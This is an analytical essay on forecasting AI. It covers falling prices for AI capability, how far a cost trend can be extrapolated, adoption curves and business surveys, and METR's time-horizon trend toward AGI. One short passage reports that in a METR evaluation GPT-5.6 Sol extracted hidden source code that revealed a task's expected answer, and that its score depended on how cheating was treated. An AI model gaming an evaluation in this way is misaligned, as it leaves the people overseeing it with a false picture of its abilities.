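Here *p* is the list price, *θ* is the model's capability and *δ*ₜ is the effect of month *t*. Changes in *δ*ₜ measure how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time. That price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

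That 40% depends partly on which benchmarks Zhu used. Six of them behaved differently for older and newer models, as they might if test questions had leaked into training data. Removing these six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it cut the rate of decline by more than half under two of Zhu's three statistical methods. If a new model has memorised some answers, it can match an older model's score with less ability, and part of the apparent fall in price isn't real. The same problem could inflate any estimate based on public benchmarks.

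The choice of period matters even more. Zhu's index fell by about 56% between January and December 2025, then rose by about 5% in the first seven months of 2026, although the uncertainty range for the 2026 figure includes a fall. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. A forecaster extending the 2025 trend would have expected another large fall by July 2026, while one using only the 2026 data would have expected none.

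Zhu's rate is much lower than Epoch's even without averaging over the whole market. The price of the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025, a measure closer to Epoch's, fell by only 37% a year. Above the 75th percentile, it fell by 57%. The remaining differences are the period and the level of ability, and a median model of early 2025 was probably cheap already. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also found a slower rate than Epoch's, using a longer series in which token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or about threefold a year.

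### Cheaper tokens and cheaper tasks

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price halves but a new model uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs five times as much. Models that reason at length before answering have made this common. Epoch AI also argues that harder tasks often need more steps, and therefore longer outputs, however well the developer has trained the model.

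Running the best available models has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a benchmark on them rises threefold to 18-fold a year. They cite the roughly $3,000 per task that OpenAI spent to run a version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. On the graduate-level science questions, about half of the progress in scores was associated with higher spending. A given ability can get cheaper while the newest ability gets more expensive, so anyone forecasting cheap AI has to specify whether customers will accept an older level of ability or pay for the newest.

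Some American firms seem willing to use models that are not the best available. Fortune (2026) reported, using data from the corporate spending platform Ramp, that the price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Between early August and September, frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% to 45%. The 41% fall in price reflects both price cuts and a switch to cheaper models, so it does not measure the change in the price of a fixed capability.

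List prices also don't always reflect what customers pay. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the basic prices at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to Forkast. But it cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%, which the company expected to reduce bills by about 25% for typical work and up to 45% for some agents. Zhu's index would not include this saving. Prices can rise too. Google's introductory price for Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, doubles on 1 January 2027.

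Researchers disagree about whether completing a task at a given level of capability has become cheaper, but the better evidence favours a rapid fall in cost for benchmark tasks. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the decline at 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, Epoch's researchers measured the cost of completing tasks since 2023 and compared different models, reasoning settings and token limits. Gundlach and colleagues also counted tokens and found a rate almost as high. Zhu's own data do not show a decline, but they are too weak to rule one out, because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data, and Zhu accepts that they cannot test Epoch's result.

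An insurer would still have to compare the AI's cost with a claims handler's. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, makes this kind of comparison by counting a task as affordable only if AI does it for less than a set fraction of the human cost. The fractions it uses range from a quarter down to a thirty-second. AI fails more often on longer tasks, but the longer tasks it does complete are more likely to be affordable. For long tasks, lack of ability may therefore be a bigger obstacle than price.

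Checking the AI's work may also cost more than the AI. Suppose an insurer spends $1 per claim on AI and $2 on having a person check the result. If the AI becomes 100 times cheaper, the total falls only from $3 to $2.01. The insurer would save much more if the AI became reliable enough for people to check only one claim in ten, but a price trend does not show when that will happen.

### From a dollar to a cent

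Suppose AI can already do a task for 1 dollar, and a firm would use it everywhere if it cost 1 cent. If the price falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will reach 1 cent in ln 100 / ln *r* years. That is 2.9 years if the price falls fivefold a year, 2 years if it falls tenfold and 1.2 years if it falls 50-fold.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Fall per year | Years from $1 to 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
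| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | To March 2025 | 50-fold (median) | 1.2 |
| Epoch AI | Cost of completing tasks | Since 2023 | 13-fold | 1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 9 |

Zvi's claim that the same intelligence will soon cost orders of magnitude less fits the first three rows well. Zhu's estimate implies that a price drop that large would take most of a decade. Whether a firm planning for 2028 should expect the task to be cheap by then depends on which price index it uses.

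### How far ahead a cost trend can be trusted

All of these dates assume that a past rate will continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well that assumption had worked for other technologies. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the log cost in year *t*, *μ* is the average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The shocks accumulate because nothing in the model pulls the cost back to its old trend line. If a shortage makes chips 10% more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%.

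To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average change over the past *m* years and extend it from the latest cost. The expected squared error, in units of *K*², is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in estimating the trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster's uncertainty about *K*. The formula works only if *m* is greater than 3.

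Farmer and Lafond collected cost data on 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only the previous five yearly changes, which produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model fit once it allowed one year's shock to carry over partly into the next. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but at longer lead times costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted.

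The result supports forecasting by trend, since people could estimate the size of the errors in advance. With 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond could forecast that solar panels would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, and give a probability of about 5% that they would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. But they chose their 53 technologies when they could already see the whole cost history. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting AI prices today cannot know whether, in ten years, AI will belong with the technologies they kept or the ones they dropped.

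The AI record is also very short. A series that starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 contained three full yearly changes by the end of 2026. With *m* = 3, the expected squared error is infinite. With four changes and a forecast two years ahead, the expected squared error is 3 × (2 + 1) = 9, so a typical error is 3*K*. With 16 changes, a typical error would be about 1.6*K*.

Suppose the cost of the 1-dollar task has fallen tenfold a year and *K* is 0.5, about twice the value for transistors. The forecast for two years ahead is 1 cent. If the forecast is based on four yearly changes, a typical error is 1.5 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 4.5, so the task could easily cost between 0.2 and 4.5 cents. With 16 yearly changes, the factor would be 2.2.

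The true *K* for AI could be much higher, because Farmer and Lafond found that costs that fall faster are also more volatile. Their fitted line is roughly *K* = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly fall in log cost. A tenfold yearly fall is 2.3 in natural logs, so *K* would be about 1.8 and a typical error would be a factor of about 200. With an error that large, the task might cost $2, twice what it costs now. This estimate extends their line far beyond the data, since DNA sequencing, whose cost fell fastest in their sample, got only about 2.3 times cheaper each year.

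More frequent data would help only a little. Monthly prices give a better estimate of *K*, but the estimated trend still depends only on the first and last prices. AI prices also fall in jumps, so moving an endpoint by one month can change the result. When Zhu started the series in February 2025 instead of January, the estimated yearly decline changed from 40% to 35%.

Forecasting costs from cumulative production instead of time would probably not help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared trends over time with Wright's law, under which costs fall as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' forecasts were off in the same direction and by similar amounts.

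These errors, like errors about AGI, can also be expressed in years. When a cost falls tenfold a year, an error of a factor of 4.5 equals about eight months. But on Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a two-year forecast based on four yearly changes has a typical error of about 2.3 years, whether the cost falls tenfold a year or by only 40%, because the volatility of a cost's yearly changes rises almost in proportion to how fast the cost falls. A firm that expects the task to cost 1 cent in two years could therefore be wrong by more than two years.

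## When cheap AI becomes widely used

A firm could know exactly when a task will cost 1 cent and still not know when its competitors will start using AI for it. Forecasters usually predict adoption by fitting an S-shaped curve to the adoption rate so far and extending it. Few people use a new technology at first, then many take it up within a few years, and then growth slows until the adoption rate levels off at its saturation level.

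### The hybrid corn curve

The classic study of such curves is about maize. Iowa's farmers planted hybrid seed on 6% of their corn acreage in 1935 and on 90% in 1940, when farmers in Georgia had hardly started. To compare 31 states, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the figures for each:

*P* = *K* / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bt*)))

Here *P* is hybrid seed's share of corn acreage at time *t*, *K* is the saturation level, *b* is the speed, and *a* moves the whole curve earlier or later. At any moment the share grows at a rate of

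d*P*/d*t* = *bP*(*K* − *P*)/*K*

Growth is therefore slow when few farmers use the seed, fastest when *P* is half of *K*, and slow again when few farmers are left to adopt it. An area takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of its saturation level if *b* is 1, and eight years if *b* is 0.5. The curve never reaches zero, so it has no starting point, and Griliches used the date when an area reached 10% of *K* instead.

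| State | Start | Speed (*b*) | Saturation level (*K*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% |

Profit explained much of the variation in all three parameters. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains that seed companies first entered the areas where they could sell the most seed, and that the South had few good hybrids before the mid-1940s. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, which meant more extra bushels on good land, so farmers there switched faster. Some farmers on the driest land would have lost money by switching, and adoption there leveled off well below 100%.

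Griliches estimated *K*, the saturation level, by eye. He plotted each state's figures on graph paper on which a logistic curve becomes a straight line if *K* is right, and tried different values until the points lined up. This worked because most of the curves were nearly complete, but some of the values soon looked too low. In his 1957 study, he put saturation at 60% in Mississippi and 53% in Louisiana, but three years later he wrote that use in the South was still moving towards roughly 70 to 80%. He warned that the saturation level is "not unique or constant", because better hybrids or a better market for corn would change it.

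The corn study is also relevant to the objection that better systems will replace today's AI before it has finished spreading. Farmers kept replacing older hybrids with newer ones, and the use of hybrid seed as a whole still rose smoothly. A forecaster could likewise predict the use of AI as a whole without knowing which models people will use in 2030. But the forecast would no longer be about AI of today's ability. Better models would probably raise both *K* and *b*, and a forecaster can't use an adoption survey to separate their effect from the spread of existing systems.

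### Imitation and cost thresholds

The logistic curve describes adoption without explaining why people adopt. Marketing researchers often use a model that includes a reason, which Frank Bass published in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). In each period, some people buy a product independently of what others do, and some buy it because others already have:

*n*(*t*) = [*p* + (*q*/*M*) *N*(*t*)] × [*M* − *N*(*t*)]

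*N*(*t*) is the number of people who have already adopted, *M* is the number who eventually will, and *n*(*t*) is the number of new adopters. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the chance that a remaining non-user adopts in a given period without influence from earlier adopters. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how much the chance of adopting rises as others adopt. For example, when half the eventual users have adopted, the chance is *p* + *q*/2. If *p* is zero, the equation becomes the logistic curve, with *q* as the speed and *M* as the saturation level.

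*The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives the example of a room temperature control unit with *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.41 and a market of 16 million. In the first year nobody has a neighbour to imitate, so 10% of the market, 1.6 million people, buy one. Sales then rise to 2.0 million, 2.4 million and, in the fourth year, 2.5 million. They fall in the fifth year because more than half the possible buyers already own one.

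Bass tested the model on past sales of eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. Forecasters can use it before a product has any sales by taking *p* and *q* from a similar product. Lilien and colleagues warn that this biases forecasts towards success, since the available histories are mostly of products that caught on.

Imitation is only one possible reason for an S-shaped adoption curve. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, describes another, from his work on the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper cost the same on any farm, so it paid only on farms with enough wheat. Large farms bought first, and smaller ones followed when the machine became cheaper relative to labour and its maker, McCormick, improved the design. If most farms are mid-sized and the minimum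 size at which a reaper pays falls steadily, a few farms adopt at first, then many, and finally the few smallest, even if every farmer knows all about reapers from the beginning.

A tenfold cut in the price of AI could lead many insurers to adopt it at once if they are waiting for the cost of handling a claim to fall below some threshold, but it would do little if they are waiting to see whether a competitor's system works. David shows that several such explanations of adoption produce the same logistic curve in aggregate data, so one cannot tell from a good fit which is right. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, therefore treats S-curves as regularities rather than causes, and considers overconfident curve fitting especially likely for technologies in their early years.

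### Why early data do not fix the saturation level

The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses provides the longest regular series on AI use by American firms. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%. For any saturation level above 10%, only one logistic curve passes through both points. The table extends three of these curves, treating the two readings as 2.15 years apart.

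| Saturation level | Speed (*b*) | Late 2026 | Late 2028 | Late 2030 | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.49 | 15% | 33% | 57% | About 2030 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 15% | 29% | 44% | About 2032 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 13% | 18% | 19% | Never |

After one year the highest and lowest curves differ by about 2 percentage points, which survey noise could easily hide. After five years they differ by 37 points. The readings between the two end points also do little to distinguish the curves. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the rate rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rate of about 5.7% in September 2024. The three curves give 5.9%, 6.0% and 6.2% for that date.

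This is because (*K* − *P*)/*K* in the growth equation is close to 1 when *P* is small, whatever *K* is, so early growth is nearly exponential and depends almost entirely on *b*. The saturation level *K* begins to matter only when growth slows, and by then much of the diffusion to be predicted has already happened.

More sophisticated statistics do not remove the problem. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations and found that the estimates changed as they added later observations. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated size of the eventual market rose by about 5% and the estimated *q* fell by about 10%. The estimated market was often close to the number of adopters at the end of the data, which implied that diffusion was about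 to stop.

They then simulated data from the Bass model itself, so that the model was correct by construction, and the same drift appeared. In conditions like those of real marketing studies, the fitted model could underestimate the eventual market by 20% and overestimate *q* by 30%. Van den Bulte and Lilien attribute this to the data, which contain too little information to estimate three parameters at once. When they tried more flexible models on six innovations, the drift was larger. They conclude that errors this large make long-term forecasts from such models problematic.

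*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports that the estimates can drift in opposite directions, depending on whether the true curve is skewed towards early or late adoption. Because nobody knows the skew of the AI curve yet, a forecaster can't correct for the bias by adding a fifth to every estimate.

Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating the eventual market separately, for instance by asking people about their long-term plans, and fitting only *p* and *q* to the data. For AI, this means estimating how many firms have work that AI could do at a profit. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, according to Allen, and it isn't obvious how many plumbers or hairdressers will ever use AI to produce what they sell. That depends partly on what AI will be able to do, so a long-range forecast of diffusion needs a forecast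 of capability, or at least an assumption that capability won't change.

### What counts as using AI

The old Census question was meant to capture the use of AI in producing goods or services, rather than for simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 the Census Bureau replaced it with a question about use in any business function, and by the end of the year the reported rate was about 18%. In manufacturing, the new wording produced a figure more than twice as high as the old one. Joining the two series would make AI use appear to nearly double in a matter of weeks, so *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* keeps them separate. Because the old question was dropped, nobody will find out which of the three curves in the table was right.

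Growth since then has been steady but modest. The new measure ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, close to what firms had expected six months earlier, according to the trade publication TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper.

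Other surveys give far higher figures for roughly the same period. Allen compares the Census series with the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers individuals, and with a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, adds a version of the Census figure that weights each firm by its number of employees.

| What the survey measured | Period | Share |
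|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
| Workers at such firms, from Census data | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers at firms using AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| Workers at firms using large language models, according to executives | November 2025 | 54% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
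| Workers who used it for work every day in the past week | November 2025 | 12% |

Allen thinks the gap between the Census figure and the executives' 78% comes largely from counting firms in one survey and workers in the other, since large firms use AI more and employ most people. But weighting the Census data by employment raises the figure only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points. Much of the rest must therefore come from the other differences Allen discusses. Firms that answer the Census may still take the question to mean substantial use. Executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI, and may also know about uses that other respondents missed.

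Large firms also count as AI users more easily. In Census data to August 2026, Poleg finds that about a fifth of the smallest firms use AI, compared with more than a third of the largest. A company with 10,000 employees counts as a user if one department uses AI, while a company with three employees has few people who might use it. Allen notes that AI may still affect the larger firm's business less.

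The Census Bureau counts each company that reports using AI once, however much the company uses it. One insurer might have a marketing employee who asked a chatbot to shorten a press release, while another has rebuilt its claims department so that AI reads each claim, proposes a payment and passes only the doubtful cases to a person. Griliches avoided this problem in his study of hybrid corn by measuring acres instead of farmers. Almost no farmer planted all of his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried it was much higher than the share of corn grown from it. The equivalent for AI would be the share of claims, contracts or lines of code that AI handles, but no regular national survey reports that.

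A forecast of when half of workers will use AI can shift by years depending on how use is measured. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the share of workers using generative AI for work rose from 31% to 41%, and the share using it daily rose from about 9% to 12%. If each share follows a logistic curve that levels off at 100%, any use reaches 50% in about October 2026 and daily use in about 2032. Two observations are far too few for a serious forecast, but these dates are more than five years apart even though both curves describe the same workers and the same technology.

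Even people who use AI every day may not use it much. Among the executives in the Atlanta survey, 35% used AI for up to an hour a week and another 29% for between one and five hours. The largest adoption figures are the least informative about how much people use AI. Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, but that number includes anyone who asked it a single question.

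Firms' reported use of AI has grown more than their reported gains from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents beyond pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. An investor who looked at only one of these figures would conclude that diffusion was either advancing rapidly or stalled, depending on which one they chose.

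### The cost of reorganising

One explanation for the difference between those two figures is that firms have bought the technology but have not yet made the complementary investment it needs to pay off, meaning changes in process, training, software and law. Even hybrid corn needed such investment. According to David, the new plants gave their full yield only with more fertiliser and water, so a farmer might have to buy tanks, dig a well and control the extra weeds. The farmer also needed credit, in case bad weather ruined the crop and left him unable to buy next year's seed.

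David's best-known example is the electric factory. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he explained why electric power took so long to raise productivity after the first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach about half until around 1920. Factory productivity surged in the following decade.

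As Narayanan noted in his keynote, owners gained little by replacing only the steam engine. The overhead shafts that carried power to the machines remained. They had to keep turning even if only a few machines were in use, and a fault could stop a whole floor. Some owners used several motors, each driving a shorter shaft for a group of machines, but this too left the building unchanged. The bigger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Without shafts, a factory could be a lighter, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest.

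Existing factories still ran, though, and an owner with a sound steam-powered building had little reason to tear it down. The cost of switching included the value of whatever electricity made obsolete. New industries and new buildings electrified first, so the pace depended partly on how fast old factories wore out. Cheaper electricity helped, but a four-storey mill was still poorly suited to unit drive.

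Technologies that do not need new buildings can also spread slowly, at least by some measures. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) uses patents, job postings and companies' earnings calls to track where firms hire people to work with new technologies. The hiring starts in a few places, mainly Silicon Valley and the Northeast, and takes around 50 years to spread fully across the United States. Hiring data can miss earlier use, since a firm far from those places could well use a technology long before it hires specialists in it.

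Reorganising can also make a technology look worse than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that firms spend heavily on new processes and skills, which official statistics mostly do not count as investment. Suppose an insurer with 100 employees settles 100,000 claims a year, then takes ten of them off claims for a year to redesign the work. The firm settles 90,000 claims that year, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten employees have built something valuable. The next year all 100 work on claims and settle 120,000. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because the statistics never recorded the redesign as an asset that contributes to the result. A graph of measured productivity therefore dips and then rises steeply, roughly in the shape of a J.

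They estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level if the measure had included hidden investment in computer hardware and software. Under the J-curve, flat earnings or productivity figures are as compatible with waste as with rapid diffusion of AI, because an insurer whose redesign fails goes through the same dip as one whose redesign succeeds. Only the later rise distinguishes the two, so McKinsey's flat 37% is weak evidence either way.

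Byrne Hobart, who writes the business newsletter The Diff, argues in *Technological Progress is a Stack of S-Curves* that new processes often begin with a steep fall in output and bring gains only later. The willingness of people, institutions and capital markets to cover that temporary loss, he argues, "sets a speed limit on growth". Hobart's dip is a real loss of output, whereas part of the dip that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe exists only in the statistics. A firm that is settling fewer claims needs cash as well as patient shareholders, while a firm that is merely undercounting its investment needs only the patience.

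The price of AI may matter less at this stage than past trends in token prices suggest. Suppose the insurer's redesign costs $10 million and, starting a year later, saves $3 million a year after subtracting a $200,000 annual bill for AI. The project would pay for itself in about 4.3 years, or 4.1 if the AI were free. But if the redesign cost only $5 million, because consultants had done the same job elsewhere and the software came ready-made, it would pay for itself in 2.7 years. A board that requires projects to pay for themselves within three years would reject the $10 million redesign even if AI were free, but would approve the $5 million one.

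Hobart expects something like this second change. He writes that the dip in the J gets shallower as adoption grows, because each organisation that adopts a new way of working makes it easier for the next. For example, people did not always share financial information by sending an Excel file, but once enough of them did, it was hard not to. He thinks that chief executives who tell their staff to use AI by default are now spreading AI in the same way. If he is right, adoption could speed up without any improvement in the models. The same mechanism could also work in reverse. In a recession, many firms could run short of cash at the same time and postpone reorganising, and a curve fitted to earlier years would not predict the slowdown.

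Firms also have a reason to wait even when they can afford to reorganise. *Diffusion* (Bryan, 2024) explains this as option value. When adoption has a fixed cost and the benefits become clearer over time, a firm that waits avoids paying for a mistake. Fast progress in AI makes waiting more valuable. An insurer that spends $10 million fitting its claims department around this year's models may find that next year's models need a different arrangement, or hardly any. Rapid improvement can therefore delay the full use of existing AI. It does not delay chatbot subscriptions, because they cost little and firms can cancel them the next month. This may partly explain why surveys find many occasional users but little sign of rebuilt processes.

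### Compared with the personal computer

Generative AI has spread faster overall than its nearest predecessor, the personal computer. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the two from the release of their first mass-market products, the IBM PC in August 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Personal computers reached about 20% of American adults in three years, and generative AI reached roughly twice that share in about two. At work, however, the two spread at about the same speed.

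Later figures also show AI spreading faster at work than computers did. US government surveys found that about 25% of workers used a computer on the job in 1984 and about 37% in 1989, eight years after the IBM PC. Generative AI reached 41% of workers in three years. If computer adoption were a good guide to how AI will spread from here, this lead would suggest that AI could reach most workers well before the mid-2030s.

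But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that comparing the two adoption rates ignores how much people use each technology and what it costs them to start. A personal computer cost thousands of dollars in the early 1980s, and an employer who bought one usually expected somebody to use it for work. Workers can try a chatbot in a browser for free, and most of those counted as users of generative AI in November 2025 were not using it every day.

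## What a forecast of AGI extrapolates

Adoption has a natural scale, since no more than 100% of firms can use AI, but progress toward AGI does not, so forecasters have to choose one. They usually pick something measurable that rises as AI improves, estimate from data how fast it is rising, and use their own judgment to decide what level would count as AGI.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast measured progress toward AGI by computing power. Models like hers estimate when developers will have enough computing power to reach a threshold, typically the computing capacity of the human brain. Her median date for AGI was around 2050. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the same kind of model gives dates around 2030 with newer data on algorithms and computing power. The forecast can therefore shift by about 20 years even if the threshold stays the same.

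### How METR measures a time horizon

Many current forecasts extrapolate a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

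Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, as Griliches did for hybrid corn. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, this curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. It can be written as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *P* is the chance that the AI succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

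If *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 1, the AI succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks and 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. The first two figures are similar to those for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, and Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result.

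The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks, but the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

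### Which trend to extend

The doubling time depends heavily on where the series starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated three rates. The fourth row below comes from its November update.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
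| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, after it published the first three rates.

By then the best models could do nearly everything in the test. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

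METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), uses much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers spent much of their computing power on reinforcement learning. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown has yet to appear.

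Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is less dependent on one set of tasks because it combines many benchmarks. Most models take only some of the tests, so a simple average would favour a model that took the easy ones. Epoch instead estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time, from an equation of this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are conventions, as they are in Celsius.

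The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch's index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the two rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's latest figure. This agreement is only a partial check, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

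### From 16 hours to a year

If a horizon is now *H*₀ and AGI requires *H*, the wait is

*T* = *D* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀)

where *D* is now the doubling time. Take 16 hours as the horizon on 1 April 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.

| Doubling time | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | December 2027 |
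| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

The longest wait in the table is about 4.5 times the shortest. The wait is 2.2 times as long at the slowest rate as at the fastest, and 2.1 times as long for the higher threshold as for the lower one, so the choices of rate and threshold contribute almost equally. At a doubling time of four months, raising the threshold from a month to a year adds 14 months. For the one-year threshold, going from the fastest rate to the slowest adds two years.

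Choosing a success rate also sets a threshold. On the curve with *β* = 1, the 80% horizon is two doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the forecast date eight months later, and requiring 99% makes it more than two years later.

Errors in the starting point matter much less. If the true horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was 32 hours, every date in the table comes only one doubling time earlier. Starting from a horizon of one 40-hour week at OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives April 2027 and May 2028. Those dates are within about two months of the middle row, even though METR had changed many of the tasks.

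This trend is the best case for extrapolating. It has held since 2019, over task lengths from seconds to days, while the record of prices for AI of fixed ability covers about half as many years. METR compared several curves for models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date.

METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Adoption forecasters have the same difficulty estimating saturation levels. Fitting an exponential avoids this problem by assuming there is no ceiling, at least before the horizon reaches the threshold.

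### From a test to a job

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The people it times know little about the project beforehand, so an employee who knows it well may need much less than eight hours for the same task. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

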